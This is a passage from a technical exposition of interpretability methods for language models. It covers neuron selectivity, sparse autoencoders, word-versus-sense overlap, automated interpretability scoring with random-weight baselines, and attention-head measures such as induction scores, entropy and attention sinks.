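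The number of Rosetta neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. In the Pythia models, the average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of all other neurons stayed near zero. Larger models therefore contain a greater number of highly selective neurons, but the typical neuron is no more selective.

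Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the result of features competing for a limited number of neurons. In their mathematical model, it is optimal for a network to give its most important features their own neurons and leave the rest in superposition. If the importance of the r-th feature falls as r^(−β), the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. The observed exponents would correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. But the model assumes superposition, so its good fit is not independent evidence that superposition occurs.

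Low kurtosis does not show that the remaining neurons are polysemantic, either. A neuron could respond to one thing and write a signal that only later layers use. Dravid and colleagues also found that, as the Pythia models grew, the passages that most strongly activated Rosetta neurons shifted towards code and mathematics, while those for other neurons did not. They then tested how well one neuron of each kind could pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. A Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also fired on JavaScript scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection.

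### How sparse autoencoders produce more selective units

If most neurons are unselective because features overlap, researchers can try to replace them with better units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the strength of one SAE feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the SAE's weights to minimise

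loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The columns of W_dec must have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z. The dictionaries are large. For example, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and aimed for 80 to 320 active features per token.

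The two-neuron layer from the first section shows why the penalty should lead to selective units. When the word is a plural noun outside quotation marks, the neurons' activations are (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary with one direction per neuron needs two units at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A dictionary that includes the diagonal direction for "plural noun" needs one unit at strength 1, for a penalty of λ, so training favours the second dictionary.

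This only works if features rarely occur together. When a plural noun is inside quotation marks, the activations are (1.41, 0). Separate units for the two features give a penalty of 2λ, but a single unit along the first axis gives only 1.41λ. If most plural nouns in the data were inside quotation marks, the SAE could reduce its penalty by learning a unit for the combination.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the units of Gemma-2-2B with those of two published SAEs of different sizes. The table gives the average separability on five labelled datasets.

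| Concepts | Base model | SAE, 16k features | SAE, 65k features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features score higher on every dataset, and the larger SAE scores higher than the smaller one. However, there is still considerable overlap between the units most active on different parts of speech. Of the 80 units with the highest average activation on each part of speech, about 38% were common to all four in the base model and 18% in the smaller SAE.

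The comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues favours SAEs in two ways. It defines a neuron as one entry of a layer's hidden state, which has no special status, rather than a neuron inside the feed-forward block. It also gives a separability of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept. SAE features fire rarely, and one that fired on only one word in the dataset would count as perfectly separable. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, SAE features still scored well above feed-forward neurons on a different measure. For that test, a language model wrote a description of each unit and then used it to predict when the unit fires.

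Greater separability also had some practical value. When Fereidouni and colleagues tried to suppress one concept without harming others, damping only the activations typical of that concept worked better on SAEs than on the base model in 38 of 40 comparisons. Switching the relevant units off completely worked better on SAEs in only 19 of 40, so the SAE features still mixed concepts too much for this method to benefit consistently.

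### The same word or the same meaning

A neuron that fires on passages about both lenders and riversides may simply be detecting the word "bank" if all the passages contain it, even though the neuron looks polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the apparent overlap between concepts comes from shared words. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters on 407 English nouns and verbs, each with at least two distinct senses, from a corpus with human-labelled senses.

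Their design crosses whether two sentences use the same word with whether the words have the same meaning. For each pair of sentences, they compared the feed-forward neurons' activations at the two words, mainly by cosine similarity. The numbers in this table are invented to show the calculation.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | 0.60 ("bank" as lender, twice) | 0.50 ("bank" as lender and as riverside) |
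| Different word | 0.30 (two synonyms) | 0.20 (two unrelated words) |

The lexical contribution ratio is the gap between the mixed conditions, divided by the full range:

R_lex = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both same − both different)

In the example it is (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. A positive ratio means that sharing a word increases overlap more than sharing a meaning does. Here sharing a word adds 0.30 and sharing a meaning adds 0.10, so the word accounts for three quarters of the 0.40 range. If the two effects are additive, the word's share is (1 + R_lex)/2 and not R_lex itself, despite the ratio's name. Ait Hou and Hwa found only a small interaction between the effects, so this formula is a reasonable way to read their results.

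Same-word pairs overlapped more than synonym pairs in all nine models. In GPT-2, R_lex fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from 87% to 65%. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, R_lex averaged 0.45. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so R_lex probably overstates the role of the word somewhat.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit this overlap from their token embeddings, because in the left-to-right models R_lex was higher in the first feed-forward layer than in the embeddings. But the increase was about 0.03 or less in five of the six such models they checked, and in later layers R_lex fell below its value in the embeddings. A simpler reading is that word identity comes from the embeddings and later layers gradually dilute it.

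They then calculated Cohen's d between the two senses of each word for individual neurons. They call a neuron sense-selective if d is above 2, and sense-blind if d is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective in the four smaller models for which they report layer-by-layer figures. Some of those may be due to chance, since d is unreliable in small samples. With five sentences per sense, the minimum in the study, about 1.3% of neurons whose activations don't depend on the sense would exceed 2 by chance if activations were normally distributed. With ten, close to the average, only about 0.03% would. The researchers also picked out the neurons that responded most consistently and specifically to each word, without using the sense labels. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

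Some SAE features had the same problem. Among SAE features active on the ambiguous words, 18% to 32% were sense-blind in GPT-2, depending on the layer, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. Quadrupling the GPT-2 dictionary from 32,000 to 128,000 features made little difference. These percentages overstate how many features are polysemantic, because a monosemantic feature for "singular noun" should fire equally on both senses of "bank". One sense-blind feature fired on 232 different ambiguous words and on 47.5% of all inputs. Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that fires on "foot", "church" and "kick" cannot be detecting any one word.

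To test causal roles, they replaced each selected GPT-2 neuron's activation at the ambiguous word with that neuron's average, in all layers at once. They did this for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group. The table gives the change in perplexity. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

| Neurons ablated | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
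| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating sense-selective neurons mostly harmed the matching sense. Averaged over the two senses, the difference between the effects on the target sense and the other sense was 6.6 times as large as when sense-blind neurons were ablated. Most of this came from sense B. For sense A, ablating random neurons changed perplexity more than ablating selective ones did, though in the opposite direction. In a separate test of whether GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense, ablating sense-selective neurons lowered accuracy by 8 points from 73%, while ablating sense-blind neurons lowered it by less than one point. The contrast was weaker in larger models. Ablating selective neurons changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as ablating the other groups in models of up to 345 million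 parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

Neurons that seem sense-blind individually can still distinguish senses as a group. On a different dataset, a classifier that used GPT-2's sense-blind neurons identified the sense with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter of neurons and 88.3% for all of them. Small differences adding up would explain this, since a hundred independent neurons with a d of 0.3 each have a combined d of 3. Scoring units one at a time misses information spread across many of them.

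Ait Hou and Hwa propose correcting a neuron's polysemanticity score by subtracting a penalty if the neuron is a word detector:

adjusted score = raw score − R_lex × (average score in the layer) × F

F is 1 for word detectors and 0 for other neurons. In GPT-2, this correction reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in layer 6, and 10.4% on average over all layers. The researchers call these figures a conservative lower bound because they counted only the top 50 detectors for each word. The correction needs sense labels, which most text does not have.

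A second method removes directions from the activations instead. For each of 62 words, it subtracts the average activations for a synonym from those for the word itself, then finds the main directions along which these differences vary. Removing 20 directions closed 37% to 51% of the gap between same-word pairs and synonyms, and removing 50 reversed the gap. But 50 directions can capture most of the variation among 62 difference vectors, so the method itself would largely produce the reversal if it was tested on the same words.

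### Why an easy description can hide a second trigger

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers often score them with automated interpretability. A language model reads passages on which a feature fires strongly and writes a description of the feature. A language model judge then uses the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages, and the feature scores well if the predictions are right.

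A good score shows only that the description works on the test passages. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the description mentions only Socrates and the test passages are chosen at random, they will probably mention neither. The judge then predicts "does not fire" every time and gets a perfect score.

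Choosing only the strongest examples causes a similar error, because one trigger may produce higher activations than another. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method that samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning and describes each cluster separately. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI researchers had labelled "possibly monosemantic", responded to quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles, among other things. However, the method always produces five clusters, and some of the descriptions are weak. For the GPT-2 XL neurons in the study, each neuron's best description separated matching text from control text with an average score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. The average over all five descriptions was 0.65, compared with 0.54 when the clusters contained random sentences.

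Zhang and Wang made the test harder by having the judge rank three passages that activate a feature weakly, moderately and strongly. Guessing would get the order right 17% of the time. Across more than 600 SAEs, the judge ordered the passages correctly in 61.8% of questions about the dominant quarter of features, those with the largest share of the SAE's activity, and in 64.1% of questions about the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant for two of the seven SAE designs. It still matters because dominant features, on which the judge did worse, appear most often in any explanation that researchers build from an SAE.

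These scores also depend on the testing procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the text collection, the sample of passages, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions, and found that these choices dominate the variation in scores. Small score differences between SAEs are therefore hard to interpret unless the SAEs were tested in the same way.

### Baselines with random weights

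A feature could be selective and easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on the same models with random weights. The study scored 100 features from each SAE. The judge saw passages with certain tokens marked and used the feature's description to decide whether those tokens had activated the feature.

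In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped, but in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. A control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding scored near chance, so the judge was not accepting everything.

This is probably because random weights preserve word identity, as with probes on untrained models. Suppose the activations entering a layer are x = Dz, where z contains the strengths of many sparse features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which contains the same sparse features in new directions. Individual words are sparse because each is absent from most positions in a text. An SAE on a random model can therefore find a feature for the token "bank", and the description "the word bank" will predict its activations well. Heap and colleagues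 found that features in the random models tended to fire on one or a few distinct tokens at every depth, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

The same problem affects Cohen's d and separability. If the texts for two concepts use different words, a feature that detects one of those words can score highly on both measures, even in a model that has learned nothing. Kurtosis is less vulnerable because random output weights should give a roughly normal projection onto the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues found that kurtosis rose sharply early in OLMo-2's training, which is consistent with this explanation.

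*SAEBench* includes a reply to Heap and colleagues. It compares SAEs on trained and untrained versions of Pythia-1B using tests based on labelled concepts, such as how well individual SAE features identify a concept. The trained model was clearly ahead on most of these tests, but only slightly ahead on automated interpretability. *SAEBench* suggests that its results may differ from those of Heap and colleagues partly because its judge decides which passages activate a feature, rather than which tokens. But Heap and colleagues had also tried this task and found similar scores for trained and random models. The two studies therefore mostly agree. SAEs do find learned structure in trained models, as Heap and colleagues accept, but a high average interpretability score does not demonstrate it. Even the labelled tests need a baseline, since an ordinary probe reached 84% accuracy on the untrained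 model's residual stream, compared with 94% on the trained model's.

Searching for features without an SAE also showed a clear difference between trained and random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the raw dimensions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and repeated the search on random versions of them. The only candidate in the random versions was in Mistral 7B, and it fired on unrelated tokens such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

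Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the SAE from a different random start. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. That fraction fell sharply for a GPT-2 with random weights, even though the features could still get high interpretability scores. Reappearance helps rule out features that are specific to a single training run, but it does not show that a feature is selective, because every SAE could learn the same mixture of concepts.

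Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They fixed either its dictionary directions or its encoder weights at random values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on identifying labelled concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge.

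The SAE version with limited movement can still learn a good deal about the model's features, because each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 uniformly random directions to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it, and a turn of 37 degrees can raise that to nearly 0.7.

A test on artificial data avoids this ambiguity because the true features are known. The researchers generated activations from 3,200 sparse features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining 71% of the variance. The best, TopK, recovered 43% of the true features. The other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

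## Reading where an attention head looks

An attention head has a grid of weights A_ij, called its attention pattern, rather than one activation per token like a neuron. The pattern is the easiest part of a head to inspect because its weights refer to actual words, but it reflects only the QK circuit and doesn't show what the head writes.

### Grammatical links in BERT

Much of the work on specialised heads goes back to Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, who examined the 144 heads of the base version of BERT. The simplest of their measures is the average attention to the previous token. For a text of n tokens, it is

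previous-token score = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{i=2}^{n} A_{i,i−1}

In BERT, four heads placed more than half of their attention on the previous token. Five others placed more than half on the next token, which is possible because BERT attends in both directions.

Testing whether a head follows grammar requires labelled sentences. In a dependency analysis, each word except the root has a parent. In "the dog chased a cat", the parent of both "dog" and "cat" is "chased", and the parent of each article is its noun. Clark and colleagues took the word that received the most attention from a given word as the head's guess at its parent, and also tried the reverse direction, from parent to child. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is then

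UAS = words with the correct parent / all words

The score is unlabelled because it ignores the type of link, such as subject or object. Unlike a probe, this method has no training step, so the result cannot reflect something a classifier learned. But a head could score well just by attending to the word a fixed distance away, since an article usually comes shortly before its noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at the best fixed distance.

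| Link | Best head (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Subject to verb | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All links | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Each figure in the middle column comes from the best of 144 heads. Selecting the best head inflates the figure a little, but cannot explain gaps of more than 40 points. The result for noun modifiers shows why the comparison is necessary. On its own, 70.4% would suggest a specialised head, but a rule that uses no information about the sentence does as well. No single head handles grammar as a whole. Another head linked mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for picking the nearest mention with the same main word and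 69% for a simple rule-based system.

Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the patterns of all heads together, along with word embeddings. Its UAS was 77, compared with 58 for a network that used word embeddings and distances but no attention. The probe scored only 30 when the patterns came from a BERT with pretrained embeddings but otherwise random weights. The trained patterns therefore contain a good deal of grammatical information, though the usual limits of probes apply.

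In models that read from left to right, a word cannot attend to a parent that comes later. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, handled this by using the attention between two words in whichever direction the model allows. They then found the best head for each type of link R and averaged the results, weighted by the number of links n_R:

model UAS = Σ_R n_R × (accuracy of best head for R) / Σ_R n_R

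This version scores a whole model rather than a single head. A model can score well even if each of its heads handles only one type of link, so the measure is useful for tracking when grammatical heads emerge in training. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) uses a similar method, but only for links involving function words such as "the" and "of".

### The induction score

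An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. To detect one, researchers generate n random tokens and repeat the sequence. If the tokens are "cup seven moss cup seven moss", an induction head at the second "cup" should attend to the first "seven". In general, a token at position i in the second copy first occurred at i − n, and its successor is at i − n + 1:

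induction score = (1/n) Σ_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,i−n+1}

A perfect induction head scores 1. With n = 50, the length Aoyama and Wilcox used, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot rely on phrases the model memorised in training.

The score also depends on other heads. For a head to attend from the second "cup" to "seven", the vector at "seven" must already encode that "cup" came before it, and a previous-token head in an earlier layer can supply this information. A one-layer model therefore cannot form induction heads.

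A high score on random tokens shows that a head can do induction, but not that it mainly does induction on ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, a report on an Anthropic tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) instead compute the score on a standard dataset, by averaging a head's attention over the pairs of tokens that fit the literal copying pattern. Both versions of the score recognise only exact repetition, which is a problem for one of the heads described below.

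### Entropy

Researchers often want to know how focused a head is before they know what it focuses on. The usual measure is the entropy of its pattern:

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij log₂ A_ij

Suppose a head can read four tokens. If it places a weight of 1/4 on each, then log₂(1/4) = −2 and the entropy is 4 × (1/4) × 2 = 2 bits. If it places all its attention on the first token, the entropy is 0 bits. The head from the first section, which put 0.8 on "keys" and 0.05 on each of four other tokens, has an entropy of 1.12 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 4, 1 and 2.2 in these three examples.

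Comparisons between entropy values depend on how they were calculated. Many papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats (2 bits is 1.39 nats). The maximum entropy also grows with the number of tokens, and Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, divide by this maximum to get a value between 0 and 1. They also warn against averaging patterns over several inputs before calculating the entropy. If a head attends only to the first token in one text and only to the second in another, its entropy is 0 bits both times. The averaged pattern splits attention equally between the two tokens and has an entropy of 1 bit, which makes the head look less focused than it is on either text.

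*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) combines entropy with position to sort the 100 heads of a small model. Two heads were sharp, with an entropy below 1 nat, and seven were broad, with an entropy above 4 nats. Three placed a weight above 0.35 on the previous token, and two did so on the current token. The remaining 86 fitted none of these categories. The clearest specialist had an entropy of 0.298 nats and placed 87.8% of its attention on the previous token. Entropy alone would have shown that this head was focused, but not which token it focused on.

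Low entropy by itself is a poor sign of specialisation, but *RADAR* (Kattamuri, Fartale and colleagues, 2025) counts a head as specialised if its entropy is below 1.5. The method tries to detect whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out. One of its inputs is called "ablation robustness", but it is calculated without ablating anything, as 1 minus a fifth of the mean entropy. Kattamuri and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proxy. Their classifier was right on 93 of 100 test prompts, so entropy may help to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, but this result does not show that the low-entropy heads are specialised or that removing them would matter.

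### Attention sinks

The most common reason for low entropy in large models is the attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions although it usually carries little meaning. In most language models it is the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured the share of heads that place more than 80% of their attention on the first token on average. The share was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version. Because so many heads attend mostly to the sink, low entropy alone does not show that a head is specialised.

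Softmax offers an explanation. The weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at some position still has to attend to something. If it attends to a token whose value vector v is close to zero, its output is close to zero as well:

output_i ≈ A_i1 W_O v_1 ≈ 0

The head then leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Clark and colleagues suggested this in 2019, before the term "attention sink" existed. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT, more than half of all attention went to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly. For words that were not nouns, the head that links direct objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to the separator had little effect on BERT's output, as measured by gradients.

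Barbero and colleagues describe a clear example, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the first token. Among the value vectors they plotted, the apostrophe's was the longest and the first token's the shortest. Entropy therefore cannot show whether the head is working or idle, because it is low in both cases. An average over ordinary text would mostly reflect the idle state, because few tokens follow an apostrophe.

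Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, treat low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive, the opposite of Kattamuri and colleagues' reading. They compared 12 scores for finding inactive heads in 14 models. For each score, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could silence 4.6% of heads on average and keep accuracy within about one percentage point of the original. With the best of the other 11 scores for each model, they could silence 12.2%, though choosing the best score afterwards favours the other scores. Still, one score, the average length of a head's output vector relative to other heads in its layer, was the best for 8 of the 14 models and among the top three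 for 13, so output size was a more reliable guide to inactivity than the attention pattern.

A head that attends to a sink may be doing nothing or broadcasting information, according to *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026). In a broadcast, many positions attend to one token whose value vector has ordinary length, so they all receive roughly the same update. The two kinds of sink have similar attention patterns but different value vectors and outputs. In DINOv2-G, an image transformer, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Another group had value vectors of normal length and outputs that were almost all multiples of a single vector.

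Interventions in image models supported the distinction. Setting the value vector of a do-nothing sink to zero had little effect, while removing a broadcasting sink's contribution changed the final representations. Removing the attention to a do-nothing sink was also disruptive, even though the sink adds nothing to the output, presumably because the weights then moved to tokens that do.

Barbero and colleagues found a more extreme case of this in language models with about 120 million parameters. If a beginning marker had always come first in training, removing it at test time eliminated the sink and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. They argue that sinks keep a model from mixing too much information between tokens. In Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in the prompt spread much further through the activations when they removed the beginning marker. Sinks were also almost absent in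 models they trained on 128-token texts and much more common in models trained on longer ones. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first token can be essential to a model even if some of the heads that attend mostly to it are expendable.

It is unclear whether images and text differ in how often sinks broadcast. In models that handle several kinds of input, a high sink score also does not show whether a head is important. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) removed heads one at a time from models that process sound and video as well as text. Removing heads with similarly high sink scores sometimes had opposite effects, improving performance in one case and reducing it in another.

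Sinks also depend on architecture, which makes entropy hard to compare between models. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) added a gate that can scale down a head's output after attention, so a head can contribute little without attending to a sink. With the gate, sinks disappeared in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave the softmax a learned sink that is not a token, but this worked less well. The learned sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

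Entropy can mislead even without attention sinks. Gupta and colleagues studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts missing values in tables and has three heads per layer in the part they examined. On a task where the answer was a × b + c, two heads in the first layer had the same normalised entropy of 0.22. With four input blocks, that is 0.44 bits, so both heads were highly focused. Ablating one had an effect of 0.076 standard deviations, the largest of any head in the model, while ablating the other had almost no effect. On a second task with 50 input features, the two heads again had similar entropies, 0.24 and 0.22, and again only the first mattered much. Both tasks were artificial and the model does not process language, but the results show that heads with the same entropy can differ in importance.

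### Distinctness between heads

The measures so far describe heads one at a time. To measure how much heads differ from one another, Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, average each head's pattern over many texts, treat the result as a vector a, and compare all pairs among the M heads:

distinctness = (1/(M(M − 1))) Σ_{g≠h} (1 − cos(a_g, a_h))

The result is 0 if all heads have the same average pattern and 1 if no two heads ever attend to the same places. Kerce and Fox call it specialisation, but it measures differentiation between heads, because the formula has no term for a feature or a job.

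Kerce and Fox applied it to small models that they trained on grade-school teaching materials. The models' unusual architecture splits the residual stream into one part that only attention updates and another that only feed-forward blocks update. In these experiments, it also limited how heads could exchange information. They kept the total width at 512 dimensions and varied the number of heads, so models with more heads had smaller heads.

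| Heads per layer | Distinctness | Average entropy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

Distinctness doubled while the loss improved by only about 2%. Kerce and Fox take this as evidence that heads learn more separate operations when there are more heads. That may be true, but entropy fell at the same time, and sharper patterns tend to be more distinct even if they are arbitrary. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over four tokens have a distinctness of 0. If each head puts all its attention on one of those tokens at random, the expected distinctness is 0.75, because both land on the same token only a quarter of the time. The study has no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 0.42 to 0.85 comes from heads learning separate operations.

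Averaging the patterns first also hides differences that depend on content. Suppose one head attends from verbs to their subjects and another from verbs to their objects, in a language with free word order. They attend to different words in each sentence, but their average patterns over many texts could be nearly identical. Clark and colleagues avoided this by calculating the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two heads' patterns at each token, then summing over tokens. In BERT, heads in the same layer were often similar.

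A separate comparison by Kerce and Fox gives better evidence of specialisation. It measured how often each head attended most to the word that a pronoun or description referred to. One head did so 48.3% of the time in a model that kept heads isolated from one another, while several heads did so about 25% to 30% of the time in a version with ordinary mixing between heads. Unlike distinctness, this measure ties a head to a particular feature, although Kerce and Fox did not ablate the head to see whether the model relied on it.

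### The dispute over attention as explanation

In the late 2010s, researchers often presented attention weights as an explanation of a model's output. If a classifier attended to the word "terrible", for example, they took that as the reason it judged a review to be negative. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation*. Across a range of language tasks, they found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered, and that very different attention weights could lead to equivalent predictions.

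This can happen because a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. If all tokens have the same value vector v, the sum is Σ_j A_ij v = v whatever the weights are. The weights also matter less whenever the vectors for different words share the information needed for the prediction, which is likely after a recurrent network has passed information along the sentence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, including a comparison with uniform weights and another with models trained from different random starts. They could sometimes find alternative weights that left the predictions intact, but those weights did poorly in a diagnostic test. They concluded that the earlier work had not shown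 attention to be useless for explanation, a weaker claim than that attention explains outputs.

Clark and colleagues wanted instead to know what a model had learned. They argued that finding a head that tracks a grammatical relation is important even if the model does not always use that head for a given task. Their claim is about selective response, whereas Jain and Wallace disputed a claim about causal role, so both can be right.

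The distinction between where a head attends and whether it affects the output still matters in current models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) looked for heads that help a translation model with phrases whose translation depends on context, such as when grammatical gender or formality must match an earlier sentence. In EuroLLM 1.7B, many heads attended strongly to the relevant words, but raising that attention to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. To test whether the heads were already attending enough, the researchers varied the attention of selected heads from 0.01 to 0.99, expecting accuracy to level off above the usual attention value if they were. They concluded instead that the heads were not crucial, and suspect that other heads attending to the same words make them redundant.

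### When the pattern points to the wrong thing

The attended token may be misleading even if a researcher only wants to know what a head responds to. Luger and colleagues give two examples from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5.

One head appeared at first to do ordinary induction, for example attending from "'m" in "I'm" to the token after an earlier "I'm". But in a poem it also attended strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this was not induction on tokens. To find out what the head was matching, Luger and colleagues broke its attention score down into learned features, similar to those of an SAE. If the vector at the current position is a sum of feature directions d_a with strengths x_a, and the vector at the attended position is a sum of directions d_b with strengths y_b, then

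h_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K h_j = Σ_a Σ_b x_a y_b (d_aᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b)

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Here, the most important pair was an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. The head was doing induction on sounds by finding an earlier word that rhymed and attending to what came next. The induction score counts the "I'm" case but not the rhyme, because it only counts matches between identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found other heads that matched words across languages, opposites, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". Such heads were more common in the middle layers, so the score probably underestimates induction there.

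The other example is a head whose most attended tokens were mostly places, along with some people and teams. When Luger and colleagues tested it on sentences they wrote themselves, it attended from a name to the one that didn't belong with it, although the most attended tokens might suggest that it connects related names. In a sentence that listed countries, for instance, it attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only one outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in a certain country, although one was not. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

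The head's query and key vectors explain the result. With the averages subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities were positively related, at +0.17, so the head's weights reverse the relationship. The head mainly lowers the scores of domestic cities rather than raising those of foreign ones, which is why Luger and colleagues call it same-set suppression. Softmax then shifts attention to the foreign city. If each of the four domestic cities scores −2 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 65% of the attention among the five, and each domestic city gets 9%.

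On natural text the head was much harder to read. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it placed 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Breaking down the score showed that the strongest pair of features was Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and Zambia at "a". The head was responding to information about Zambia that an earlier head had written into the stream at "a" when it attended from there to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

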